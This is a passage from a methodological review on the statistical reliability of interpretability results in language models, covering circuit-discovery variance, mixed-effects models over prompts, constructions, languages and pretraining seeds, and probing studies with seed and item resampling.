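A better approximation can also reduce instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a flaw in the refined gradient method. It averages the slope along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one, then multiplies this average by the total change in the activation. Suppose the slope is 4 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, and the activation changes by 1, but only in the second half. The method gives the edge a score of 2, even though the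 activation changed only where the slope was 0. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the slope at each step by the change in the activation during that step, which gives 0 here. They compared the two methods on four models, using datasets of 1,000 prompts. Overlap between repeated searches was higher or about the same with the new scores, so some of the instability came from the approximation and not from the language model.

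### Changes in the analysis settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the analysis settings. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on the greater-than task, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, although their sizes allowed an overlap of up to 0.36. Their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small was less sensitive to the settings. Three of seven combinations gave exactly the same 20 edges, and two more gave circuits that included 18 and 16 of those edges. A sixth gave five edges, only one of which was among the 20.

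Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 by varying many settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the searches were far from random, but only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a much larger grid to test whether circuits could serve as technical documentation under the European Union's AI Act. Crossing seven analysis choices for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small produced 7,561 circuits, and the median overlap between two of them was 4%. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. A third had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one overlaps with it by only 0.1%. Pairs with these two sizes make up about 18% of all pairs.

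Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how many components take part. Pairs of circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. Among circuits of the same size, the figure was 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits. Holding the prompt sample fixed barely changed the 73%, while holding the measure of circuit quality fixed lowered it to 59%. In this grid, the analyst's choices mattered far more than the sampling of prompts.

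Circuits with different edges may still do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of random words and has to continue it when it recurs. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran each search three times with new words each time. The circuits differed between bands and between runs, but a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Makou and colleagues therefore advise repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

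Their method could detect real differences. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

Mahale's circuits were less interchangeable. Their agreement on which prompts they got right was barely above chance. But the smallest circuits chose the right name only 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would, so we should expect no agreement beyond chance from them. Pairs of circuits that were each right about 95% of the time were both right or both wrong on 92% of prompts, though their few errors mostly fell on different prompts. Makou and colleagues held the method fixed and studied circuits that worked, so their result is the better guide to the effects of ordinary resampling. But it comes from a simple copying task and may not extend to tasks that a model can solve in several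 ways.

### Circuits for single prompts

The model does seem to solve the indirect-object task in several ways. Franco and colleagues found that circuits cluster by sentence format, and they examined how the clusters differ in GPT-2 small. Layer 9, head 9 copies the correct name to the output in both name orders, but the information it receives depends on the order. When the correct name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and head 9 uses that mark. When the correct name comes first, this cue doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure.

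Wu and colleagues found a sharper division in subject-verb agreement. They searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all across groups. In one case, they took a circuit found on one prompt and patched it on another to encourage a plural verb, but the model moved towards the singular.

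This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. An average over a fixed mix of formats can be stable even if the model handles no single format that way. Here is an invented example:

| Edge | Effect in format A | Effect in format B | Average |
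|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A search that keeps one edge will select edge 3, which is not the most important edge in either format. A search that keeps two will add edge 1 or edge 2, depending on which format is slightly more common in the sample. Bootstrap samples would then yield two distinct circuits, each missing the main edge for half of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues did find that the overlaps for GPT-2 sometimes clustered around more than one value, although they note that a few borderline edges could also cause this.

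Franco and colleagues group the circuits instead of averaging across formats, then represent each group by the member closest on average to the others. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, go further and explain one prompt at a time. On MMLU questions, a circuit with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered, on average, about 60% of the model's performance on a single question. Because such a circuit applies to only one prompt, there is no sampling error from the choice of prompts, but it can't support general conclusions.

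### A mixed-effects model of edge scores

Repeating the search shows the combined effect of several sources of variation. A mixed-effects model of the scores could separate them. For edge e on prompt i from template t, the exact score is

exact score(e, t, i) = μ(e) + b(e, t) + p(e, t, i)

Here μ(e) is the edge's average effect over the target population, b(e, t) is its deviation in one template and p(e, t, i) is what remains for a single prompt. Exact patching has almost no measurement error, so b and p are real differences in how the model handles the prompts. The gradient approximation adds two errors:

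gradient score(e, t, i) = exact score(e, t, i) + d(e) + g(e, t, i)

The term d(e) is the approximation's consistent error for that edge, and g(e, t, i) is the part of the error that varies from prompt to prompt. More prompts reduce the contributions of p and g to an average, and more templates reduce that of b, but neither reduces d. If the true average is 1.0 and the approximation tends towards 0.8, a million prompts will give a precise estimate of 0.8. Bootstrap samples would agree closely with one another and would not reveal the error.

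To estimate these terms, a researcher needs both kinds of score for the same prompts. Exact scores for all of GPT-2's edges on 200 prompt pairs would take about 6.5 million patched runs, but the 464 edges that ever appeared in the greater-than circuits would need only about 93,000. With both scores, the researcher could tell whether the approximation adds noise. Méloux and colleagues report that the gradient scores usually had a smaller standard deviation than the exact ones, and a mean that was proportionally smaller still. Their higher ratio of standard deviation to mean is therefore partly due to a systematic underestimate of the effects. Méloux and colleagues suggest stabilizing the averages by shrinkage, which this model's partially pooled estimates would provide.

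Analysis settings such as the ablation method or quality measure are fixed effects, because the researcher chooses them deliberately. Some of them also change the question being studied. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise of varying strength and found that the circuits changed with the strength. Weak noise tests the response to small disturbances and strong noise the response to large ones, so the results need not agree. Averaging over such settings as if they were random draws would give a number that describes neither response.

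The model also can't be fitted directly to a circuit, because it describes numbers and a circuit is a set of edges. Mahale's study came closest, by dividing up the variance in the logarithm of circuit size. The combination of ablation method and corruption type accounted for 79% of that variance, and the quality measure for less than 1%. Yet the quality measure had the largest influence on which layers and size the statements named.

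A mixed-effects model for yes-or-no outcomes could estimate how often each edge appears in a circuit, but this loses information about which edges appear together. Suppose two edges each appear in half of the bootstrap circuits. They may always appear together, as two steps of one pathway, or never together, as substitutes. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to keep the complete circuits, as bootstrapping the whole search does. A good compromise would be to resample whole templates, rerun the search on each sample, and use the mixed-effects model to explain why the scores vary. These methods don't show that a stable circuit is the right one, which is a question of causal identification.

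### Why rankings can be stable when circuits are not

Huang's ablation study seems to contradict this instability. The rank correlation of head effects between two halves of the prompts was 0.974 for GPT-2's 144 heads and 0.957 for the 72 heads of DistilGPT2, a smaller related model.

A circuit can change even when scores correlate this highly, because the correlation uses every unit's score, whereas the circuit depends on which units score above a cutoff. Suppose two sets of scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.974. The top tenths of the two sets will share about 84% of their members, for a Jaccard index of 0.73. For the top hundredths, the index falls to 0.61. Both values are below the 0.8 threshold. Real effects may overlap more, because a few can be much larger than the rest, but units near the cutoff will still move in and out of the circuit.

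Heads are also coarser units than edges. The effect of removing a head combines what it sends through all its outgoing edges, so that effect can stay the same while the route changes. Layer 9, head 9 matters for both name orders, although different edges feed it in each. A ranking of heads would miss this difference, which a comparison of edges would show.

Huang's test was also easy. Every prompt had the same format and both halves used the same ablation, computed exactly, so the correlation doesn't reflect variation between templates or approximation error. It shows that 100 prompts are enough to rank the heads for that format, but Huang tried only one way of splitting the prompts.

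A stable ranking can also come with an unstable control. To show that the chosen heads are special, researchers compare them with random heads, and the result may depend on which random heads they happen to draw. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removed random heads from three models and measured their accuracy on a copying task. Xu's original experiment used one random draw, and a later check added eight more:

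| Model | Accuracy with all heads | First random draw removed | Mean of eight further draws | Range of those eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.8 to 2.0% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.8% | 6.6% | 6.7% | 3.9 to 15.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.1% | 36.1% | 8.0% | 0.7 to 28.3% |

The seed here determines only which random heads the researcher removes as a control, so each additional draw takes little compute. In OLMo, any single draw would have given about the same result. In Pythia, removing random heads sometimes made the model several times more accurate, and Xu could not find a consistent reason. Xu recommends at least five draws when the control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

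Huang could use 1,000 random draws without new measurements, because each draw only averaged effects already measured for single heads. Huang therefore compared the average effects of removing one head at a time. Xu removed the heads together, so Xu's results include any interactions between them.

Resampling prompts or control heads still leaves the trained network fixed. Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, with different pretraining seeds, on a task that required recalling a code word. In one run, removing four first-layer heads reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing the four late-layer heads identified in another run left it at 84%. A bootstrap over prompts could return the same first-layer heads every time without revealing that another training run relies on later ones.

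## Intervention studies that treat prompts, constructions or seeds as groups

A few interpretability studies fit mixed-effects models with grammatical constructions, languages or pretraining seeds as the groups. None of the four described here reports results for the same intervention with and without the grouping, so readers must judge from the designs and published coefficients whether the grouping changed a conclusion.

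### Directions shared by seven English constructions

Boguraev and colleagues asked whether Pythia models process the dependency between a filler and its gap in the same way in seven English constructions, including embedded questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". In "I know who the man liked", the filler is "who" and the gap is the empty place after "liked". The sentence can end there because "who" is the object of "liked", whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object.

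The study used distributed alignment search on sentences from six of the seven constructions to learn a direction for each layer and word position, then patched along that direction in all seven. If the patch also switches the expected continuation in the seventh construction, the model presumably uses a similar mechanism there. The outcome was a log odds ratio, which measures how far the patch moves the model from one continuation to the other.

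Boguraev and colleagues fitted their mixed-effects model to one number for each combination of training set and evaluation set, not to results for individual sentences. To get each number, they averaged over 400 sentences at each layer and position, then kept only the highest layer average. The fixed effects were whether the evaluated construction was in the training set, whether the missing object matched the training sentences in animacy, and their interaction. Training set and evaluation construction each had a random intercept and every random slope the design allowed, as Barr and colleagues recommend.

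Both fixed-effect variables take the values 1 and −1, so adding and subtracting the published coefficients gives the predicted log odds ratios. For the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, they are:

| Evaluated construction | Animacy | Patch at the filler | Patch at the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | same | 4.04 | 11.55 |
| In the training set | different | 1.16 | 7.09 |
| Held out | same | 1.98 | 10.83 |
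| Held out | different | 0.54 | 6.77 |

A direction applied to a construction it was not trained on loses about half of its effect at the filler but only 6% at the verb, and the drop at the verb is not statistically significant. A mismatch in animacy reduces the effect at every position, although animacy plays no role in the usual linguistic accounts of these constructions.

An ordinary regression would probably lead to the same conclusions about the large effects. Small effects, such as an interaction of 0.10 at the noun, could look either more or less significant. Ordinary regression ignores variation in the slopes, which makes its standard errors too small, but it also counts differences in level between constructions as noise, which makes effects harder to detect. The published tables don't show which of these matters more, because they give coefficients and significance levels without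 standard errors or variance components.

The model also has many parameters to estimate from only seven constructions. Each grouping factor has an intercept and three slopes, which require four variances and six covariances. The two slopes for being in the training set, one for the training set and one for the construction, can't be separated. A construction is held out only when the training set is the one that omits it, so the two slopes always change together and only their sum can be estimated. The test of the fixed effect is still valid because it needs only that sum, but it amounts to seven comparisons, one for each construction, regardless of the number of sentences.

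Boguraev and colleagues base their main claim, that the constructions share a mechanism, on a different analysis. They compared transfer between filler-gap constructions with transfer to two control tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing what follows a transitive or intransitive verb. Pairwise *t* tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, showed more transfer to the filler-gap constructions than to either control at every position in single-clause sentences.

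These tests treat the combinations of training and evaluation sets as independent, although each construction appears in many of them. A greater limitation is that each control is a single task, so any peculiarity of that task could be mistaken for an effect of lacking a filler and a gap. The second control helps, and adding several more would help more than adding more sentences.

A second experiment trained directions on one construction at a time and tested whether they transfer better between constructions that share a grammatical property. Sharing inversion, as in "Who did the man like?", had a significant effect at three of the four positions. However, only one of the seven constructions has inversion, so random effects can't show whether the result generalizes to other inverted constructions. Because the model already has intercepts for how well each construction transfers to others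 and receives transfer from them, the remaining evidence about inversion is mostly how well directions trained on these questions work on the same kind of question.

Averaging over sentences before fitting the model does little harm to claims about constructions, because 400 sentences leave little sampling error. But each construction has only one template for each combination of animacy and clause number, so the random effect for construction combines the effects of its grammar and its template's wording. Taking the highest layer average biases the numbers upward, as does picking the top-ranked head in a sweep. The bias is largest where all layers have about the same true effect, as they would in a control with no effect. It therefore probably makes the control effects look larger than they are, which makes the main claim harder to support.

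### Fifteen languages and four models

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, asked a similar question about languages. For example, they might learn a direction for number agreement in Italian and then patch along it in Bulgarian. They tested subject-verb number agreement in 12 languages, name-pronoun gender agreement in 13, and a filler-gap construction in seven. The four models had 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

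The outcome was again the highest layer average, this time over 100 sentence pairs. The fixed effects were the grammatical distance between the two languages, taken from a database of syntactic features, the size of the model, and their interaction. Training language, evaluation language and model had crossed random intercepts. Boguraev and colleagues started with random slopes as well, but removed them until the software converged, which left none. The coefficients were as follows, with asterisks for *p* below 0.01:

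| Task | Patched position | Distance | Model size | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | subject | −0.577* | 0.363 | −0.043 |
| Number agreement | preposition | −0.558* | 0.268 | −0.100* |
| Number agreement | second noun | −0.432* | 0.481 | −0.078* |
| Gender agreement | name | −0.462* | 0.400 | −0.055 |
| Gender agreement | verb | −0.320* | 0.379 | −0.158* |
| Gender agreement | "because" | −0.498* | 0.550 | −0.063 |
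| Filler-gap | filler | −0.544* | −0.013 | 0.015 |
| Filler-gap | pronoun | −0.781* | −0.151 | 0.010 |
| Filler-gap | verb | −1.04* | 0.224 | −0.103 |

Directions transfer less well between languages that are further apart, but model size has no significant effect of its own. An ordinary regression, with no random intercept for model, would very likely have found one. Distance and size are both standardized, and every language pair occurs with every model, so an ordinary regression would give the two coefficients the same standard error. At three of the agreement positions, the coefficient for size is larger than the one for distance. Unless the coefficients changed a good deal, an ordinary regression that found distance significant there would also have found significantly more transfer in larger models. The random intercept prevents that mistake by accounting for the fact that the study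 has only four models, however many language pairs it tests in each.

The interaction lacks this protection. It implies that distance matters more in larger models, so it is a claim about how the slope for distance differs between four models. Without a random slope for distance within models, its test is prone to the false positives in Barr's simulations of interactions. If the four models' true slopes vary around the trend with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the standard error of the interaction is at least 0.05. With two degrees of freedom, the coefficient would then have to exceed 0.215 to be significant. None of the three significant interactions is that large, and the paper itself describes the interaction as weak.

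The effect of distance is more robust. If its slope varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 between training languages, 0.3 between evaluation languages and 0.1 between models, this variation alone would give a standard error of about 0.13 for number agreement. All three 95% intervals would still exclude zero.

Two other features of the design could exaggerate the effect of distance. Each pair of languages, such as Italian and Bulgarian, contributes eight values with the same distance, because transfer is measured both ways in four models. If something else about the pair affects transfer, such as shared vocabulary, all eight values will tend to be high or low together. A random intercept for the language pair would allow for this. The published description also doesn't exclude cases where the training and evaluation languages are the same. If the regression includes them, they combine a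 distance of zero with the highest transfer, and part of the slope reflects only that a direction works best in the language it was fitted to.

For comparisons with control tasks, the multilingual study again uses *t* tests over language pairs. One corrected *p*-value for number agreement is about 10⁻⁴¹, which is far stronger evidence than 12 languages can provide. A sign-flip test gives a more realistic figure. It takes the average difference between transfer and control for each training language, then measures how often randomly reversing the signs of these differences gives an overall average at least as far from zero. If all 12 differences are positive, only two of the 4,096 sign patterns are that extreme, so *p* is 0.0005, and the claim about number agreement would probably still hold. With the seven filler-gap languages, *p* can't fall below 0.016, which would not be significant after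 correction for two controls, three positions and four models.

The small number of groups also limits general claims about which constructions or languages supply transferable directions. In the English study, directions learned on common constructions tended to work on others, while rarer constructions tended to benefit from directions learned elsewhere. This pattern is based on only seven constructions and has exceptions. In the multilingual model mGPT, Boguraev and colleagues found that the amount of training text in a language did not consistently predict whether it supplied or received transferable directions. Languages that supplied them also tended to receive them. Boguraev and colleagues call these correlations suggestive because each is based on only 7 to 13 languages.

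### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

Trott treated pretraining seeds as groups and studied attention heads that attend to the previous token. The study covered nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For every head, Trott computed the average share of attention each token gives to the one before it, using sentences from ten English stories. Trott then took the highest-scoring head at each of 16 checkpoints. The study measured attention without intervening, so it doesn't establish what these heads contribute to the output.

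Strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, regardless of seed or model size. A single curve over training time explained 95% of the variance in the highest scores. In the smallest model, the curves for the ten stories were also very similar. The position of the strongest head varied more, and in the runs of the 14M model it was in layer 3 or layer 4.

Trott tested the effect of model size with three mixed-effects models, each with a random intercept for seed. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier (−0.18, standard error 0.05), strengthened faster (0.01, standard error 0.003) and reached a higher peak (0.07, standard error 0.01).

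A random intercept for seed assumes that run 1 of the 14M model has something in common with run 1 of the 410M model. They can't share initial weights, because the 14M model has 6 layers and 128-dimensional vectors, while the 410M model has 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional vectors. But they probably saw the training text in the same order. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists data-order files by seed number but not by model size. The random intercept can therefore represent an effect of data order that all sizes share.

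There is little sign that such an effect is large. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose final accuracy was unusually far from that of other runs of the same size. They found two, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, and both also had sudden jumps in training loss. Runs with the same seed numbers had no such problems at the other four sizes. This evidence is about accuracy, so it doesn't exclude a shared effect on attention heads.

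Trott would almost certainly have reached the same conclusions by treating seeds as unrelated across sizes. If runs with the same seed number have nothing in common, the estimated seed variance will tend to be close to zero, and the model will be nearly the same as an ordinary regression on 36 runs.

Model size is a more important grouping factor. The 36 runs are plenty for a claim about these four Pythia sizes, but a claim about how size affects such heads in general rests on only four sizes, and each may deviate from the trend for other reasons, such as its number of layers. An analyst could average the nine runs at each size and fit a line to the four averages. Even if the averages deviated from the line only because of variation between runs, the effect of size on timing would be about 3.6 standard errors, short of the 4.3 needed for significance with two degrees of freedom. The effect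 on the peak would be significant, at about 7 standard errors.

The peak has a different problem, which no random effect can correct. Trott took the highest score among each model's heads, which number 24 in the 14M model and 384 in the 410M model. If the scores in both models came from the same normal distribution, the highest of 384 would on average be about one standard deviation above the highest of 24. Part of the increase with size may therefore come from larger models having more heads. Comparing the same percentile of heads in every model would remove most of this effect.

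In another analysis, Trott correlated the training curves of every pair of runs. The average correlation was 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. An ordinary regression on these correlations gave a standard error of 0.002 for the effect of sharing a size. That is too small, because the 36 runs make 630 pairs and each run appears in 35 of them, so the pairs are not independent, as in the multilingual study. The difference may well be real.

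### Heads that help with ambiguous words

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, combined an analysis of seeds with an intervention on attention heads to find which heads help a Pythia model separate the meanings of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the model's vectors for the ambiguous noun in 504 pairs of sentences and computed *R*², the proportion of variance in human relatedness ratings explained by the distance between the vectors. The 14M model reached 0.15 in its best layer, and the 410M model reached 0.524.

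Two heads in layer 3 of the 14M model attended strongly to the word that settles the meaning. At each training checkpoint, Rivière and Trott disabled the attention patterns of each head alone and of both together by setting the relevant weights to zero. They did the same with two other heads from that layer as controls. Disabling the chosen heads lowered *R*² by 0.03 more than disabling the controls, roughly a fifth of the model's performance. In the 410M model, the corresponding difference for six heads was only 0.001 on average over layers, and there was none in the best layer.

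The regressions behind these figures have no grouping. For the 14M model, they use about 900 values from 153 checkpoints and six combinations of heads. The standard error of 0.001 therefore applies to an average over the checkpoints of one training run, with two chosen heads and two controls. It doesn't account for variation across training runs or words.

Grouping by noun matters because the 504 sentence pairs come from only 84 nouns, each used in six pairs. An *R*² of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.03 if the pairs are independent, and about 0.07 if each noun provides only one pair's worth of information. The difference in *R*² between the intact and altered models is more precise than either *R*² alone, because both models process the same sentences. A cluster bootstrap that resamples nouns would show how much more precise. The effect in the 14M model could easily remain clear in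 that analysis, but a difference of 0.001 in the 410M model needs such a check before anyone relies on it.

Rivière and Trott repeated the attention measurements, but not the ablations, in nine other runs of the 14M model. Attention to the disambiguating word again rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

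They attribute the difference in location to the initial weights because they assume all runs saw the same text in the same order. But van der Wal and colleagues changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches, so either could be responsible. The default run may also differ in its training data. The collection lists it as "pythia-14m-deduped", which suggests that duplicates were removed, whereas the nine new runs used the standard version. If so, the default run is not exchangeable with the others, and an analysis of seeds should leave it out.

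The study uses one mixed-effects model, to test whether disambiguation improves along with a sense of word order, measured by how strongly a run prefers "wooden beam" to "beam wooden". With seed as a random intercept, the coefficient was 0.04 and its standard error 0.001. The intercept accounts for some runs being better throughout, but not for the similarity of neighbouring checkpoints or the training trend that all nine runs share. The model includes a term for training time, but that term is a straight line on a log scale, while both abilities improve in sudden steps, so almost any two skills that a language model acquires around step 1,000 would appear related in this analysis.

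Adding a random intercept for checkpoint would make the analysis more useful by comparing runs at the same point in training, to test whether those with a stronger sense of word order are also better at disambiguation. Nine runs might be too few to tell, but the estimate would no longer depend mainly on both skills improving with training.

Extending the ablation to the nine runs would take little computing, since each model has only 14 million parameters. In each run, the researcher would use half of the nouns to find the head that attends most strongly to the disambiguating word. The researcher would then compare the loss on the other half when that head is disabled with the loss when a control head in the same layer is disabled. If all nine differences had the same sign, a sign-flip test would give a *p*-value of 0.004, and the claim would apply to new runs of the training recipe.

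### One patching result analysed both ways

The study of ten Pythia-160M runs by He and colleagues nearly allows a direct comparison, because the success rates quoted earlier for the best head, 99.4% in one run and 23.6% in another, put a lower bound on the uncertainty.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the best head's average success rate across training runs. Treating the results for 1,000 prompt pairs in each of ten runs as 10,000 independent results gives a standard error of at most 0.5 percentage points. If runs are the groups, the standard error depends on the standard deviation of the ten success rates. Two rates this far apart make that standard deviation at least 17.9 points, whatever the other eight are. The standard error is then at least 5.7 points, more than 11 times as large as when all results are treated as independent, and a 95% confidence interval for the average across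 training runs extends at least 12.8 points on each side of the estimate.

The gap matters for any claim about the training recipe. A researcher might report from the naive analysis that one prompt format or task has a success rate five points higher than another. If the two rates came from different training runs, that difference would be well within the variation between runs. If they came from the same runs, the researcher should compute the difference within each run and analyse those ten differences, which might vary much less.

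Runs with similar average performance can still differ in how they answer individual prompts. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the default run of the same model size. Agreement at the end of training was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Researchers running a patching study should therefore expect an interaction between seed and prompt as well as differences between whole runs.

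The multilingual data would allow a fuller reanalysis, because Boguraev and colleagues have published their templates, learned directions and code. It would have four steps:

1. Rerun the patches and save the log odds ratio for every sentence pair and layer, instead of only the averages. For number agreement, 100 sentence pairs for each of 132 ordered pairs of different languages in four models give 52,800 rows per position at one layer.
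2. Choose the layer for each direction using half of the sentence pairs in its training language, and use only that layer in every other language. This avoids taking a maximum over noisy averages.
3. Fit an ordinary regression, then the published model with random intercepts only.
4. Fit a model that also has random slopes for distance and an intercept for each pair of languages.

In lme4, the last model could be

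`odds ~ distance + model + (1 + distance | train_lang) + (1 + distance | eval_lang) + (1 | pair) + (1 | eval_lang:sentence)`

The four models are a fixed effect here because four are too few to estimate how slopes vary between models in general. The result would apply to these models, and the analyst could add an interaction between model and distance to see whether the effect of distance has the same sign in all four. If the three analyses gave similar intervals for distance, the simpler ones would be enough. If the last interval were much wider, the analyst could use the variance components to decide whether to add more training languages, evaluation languages or sentences.

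The Pythia collection offers a similar unused opportunity for seeds. EleutherAI lists three extra runs of the 160M model that changed only the data order and three that changed only the initial weights. Repeating He and colleagues' head exchanges in these six runs would help show whether data order or initial weights make the best head's success rate vary so much. With three runs of each kind, the comparison could detect only a large difference between the two effects.

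## Probing and representation studies

Refitting a probe takes little compute, so probing papers often report more repetitions than patching papers do. But many of those repetitions use the same model and the same data, while the conclusions are about other questions, datasets or models. At least seven things can vary in a probing result:

| What varies | What the variation shows |
|---|---|
| Test items | whether the result holds for other questions of the same kind |
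| Source datasets | whether it holds for other kinds of question |
| Data splits | whether it depends on which items trained the probe |
| Probe seeds | whether refitting the probe changes it |
| Layers | where in the network the information is available |
| Models | whether it holds for other released models |
| Pretraining seeds | whether it holds for another training run of the same model |

Layer is normally a fixed effect, because layers have an order and researchers choose them deliberately. The probe seed matters least for the most common kind of probe, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This kind of probe has a single best solution, so a new seed gives almost the same result unless it also changes the training data.

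### A mixed-effects model for single test items

Most papers report one score per dataset and model, which hides the items on which the probe failed. A mixed-effects model can use the result for every item. Suppose a researcher trains one probe per model on a single dataset, then tests all the probes on several other datasets. For item i of dataset d in model k, the log odds that the probe is right are

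log odds(d, i, k) = μ + v(d) + q(d, i) + m(k) + w(d, k)

- μ describes a typical item, dataset and model.
- v(d) is the random intercept of a dataset. If its variance is large, a good score on one dataset is weak evidence about the next.
- q(d, i) is the random intercept of an item. A large variance means that some questions are hard for the probes of every model.
- m(k) is the random intercept of a model. A large variance means that the property is easier to read from some models than from others.
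- w(d, k) is the interaction. A large variance means that a probe can transfer well to one dataset in one model and badly in another.

Items are crossed with models and nested in datasets, so in lme4 the model is

`right ~ 1 + (1 | dataset/item) + (1 | model) + (1 | dataset:model)`

fitted with the `glmer` function and `family = binomial`. If μ is 1.1, the probe is right 75% of the time on a typical item. If the standard deviation between datasets is 1, a typical item from a dataset one standard deviation below average has a success rate of only 52%.

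To compare two probing methods, the researcher adds method as a fixed effect with random slopes for model and dataset, since one method may be better only on some models or datasets. The researcher needs several probes per model, trained on different data, to find out whether particular items are hard for particular models.

Many truthfulness studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. When each question has one true and one false answer, an item-level version can count the probe as right on a question if it scores the true answer higher.

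### Tests over probe seeds

A common way to compare two probing methods is to train each with several seeds and run a *t* test on the scores:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the difference between seeds / √number of seeds)

The denominator shrinks toward zero as the researcher adds seeds. Any difference that is not exactly zero on this model and these test items will therefore become significant eventually. In an invented example, one method has an AUC 0.005 higher than the other, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds:

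| Seeds | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.001 |

If another sample of test questions would typically change the difference by 0.01, a difference of 0.005 is well within that noise, whether the researcher used three seeds or 50. The test shows only whether the difference would persist if the researcher retrained the probes.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used probes to study how 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, represent whether an answer is correct. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They used three seeds for each model, which controlled the train-test split and other random steps. In ten of the 11 models, the standard deviation of probe AUC across seeds was below 0.02.

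That spread is small partly because of the design. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the questions into five parts and tests the probe on each part in turn. All three seeds therefore test the same 817 questions and don't show how the probe would do on others.

The main comparison doesn't depend on this because the differences are so large. In GPT-2 small, the probe reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies across repeated answers to the same question. With 817 questions, the standard error of either figure is only 0.01 to 0.02, so an analysis that treats questions as random would reach the same conclusion about TruthfulQA. If the methods differed by only 0.01, the conclusion could depend on the analysis.

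### Pretraining seeds and the Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues dealt with this problem in a 2021 case study of gender bias. They trained a small network on top of BERT's frozen activations to decide which person a pronoun refers to. The test sentences covered 60 occupations, and the bias score was the correlation between the system's bias for each occupation and its actual share of women and men.

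To reduce the bias, they either trained BERT from the start on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns, or continued training existing BERT models on that text. Training from the start gave a bias score 0.064 lower than continued training. A paper that treated the occupations as fixed would have reported a clear improvement, because *p* was 0.005 when the Multi-Bootstrap resampled only the pretraining seeds. However, *p* was 0.053 when it resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when it resampled both.

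The same study trained five small networks on each BERT model to separate the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the small network's seed. Averages of five networks had a standard deviation of 0.11 when the networks shared a BERT model, but only 0.05 when they were drawn at random from all the models. The two figures would be about the same if the BERT model made no difference. The gap implies that the pretraining seed accounts for at least two-thirds of the variance between single networks, so retraining the small network on one BERT model would have missed most of the uncertainty.

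Later evidence suggests that ordinary linguistic probes vary less across seeds. van der Wal and colleagues found that representations stayed similar across seeds for all seven of their probing tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and recognizing names. Those tasks have far more test material than 60 occupations, and the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of text. In Sellam and colleagues' study, seeds mattered more on unusual data. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. On ordinary test items, models that shared a pretraining seed agreed 94% of the time, and models with different pretraining seeds agreed 90% of the time. On items designed to defeat simple shortcuts, those figures fell to 88% and 82%.

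Few larger models come with several pretraining runs. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another team trained ten 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models from different seeds but didn't release them. Recent probing studies mostly use released models with one run each, so their random effect for "model" mixes differences in architecture, data and seed.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a part-of-speech probe, the researcher creates a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and trains a second probe to predict these tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small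 neural networks with similar part-of-speech accuracy.

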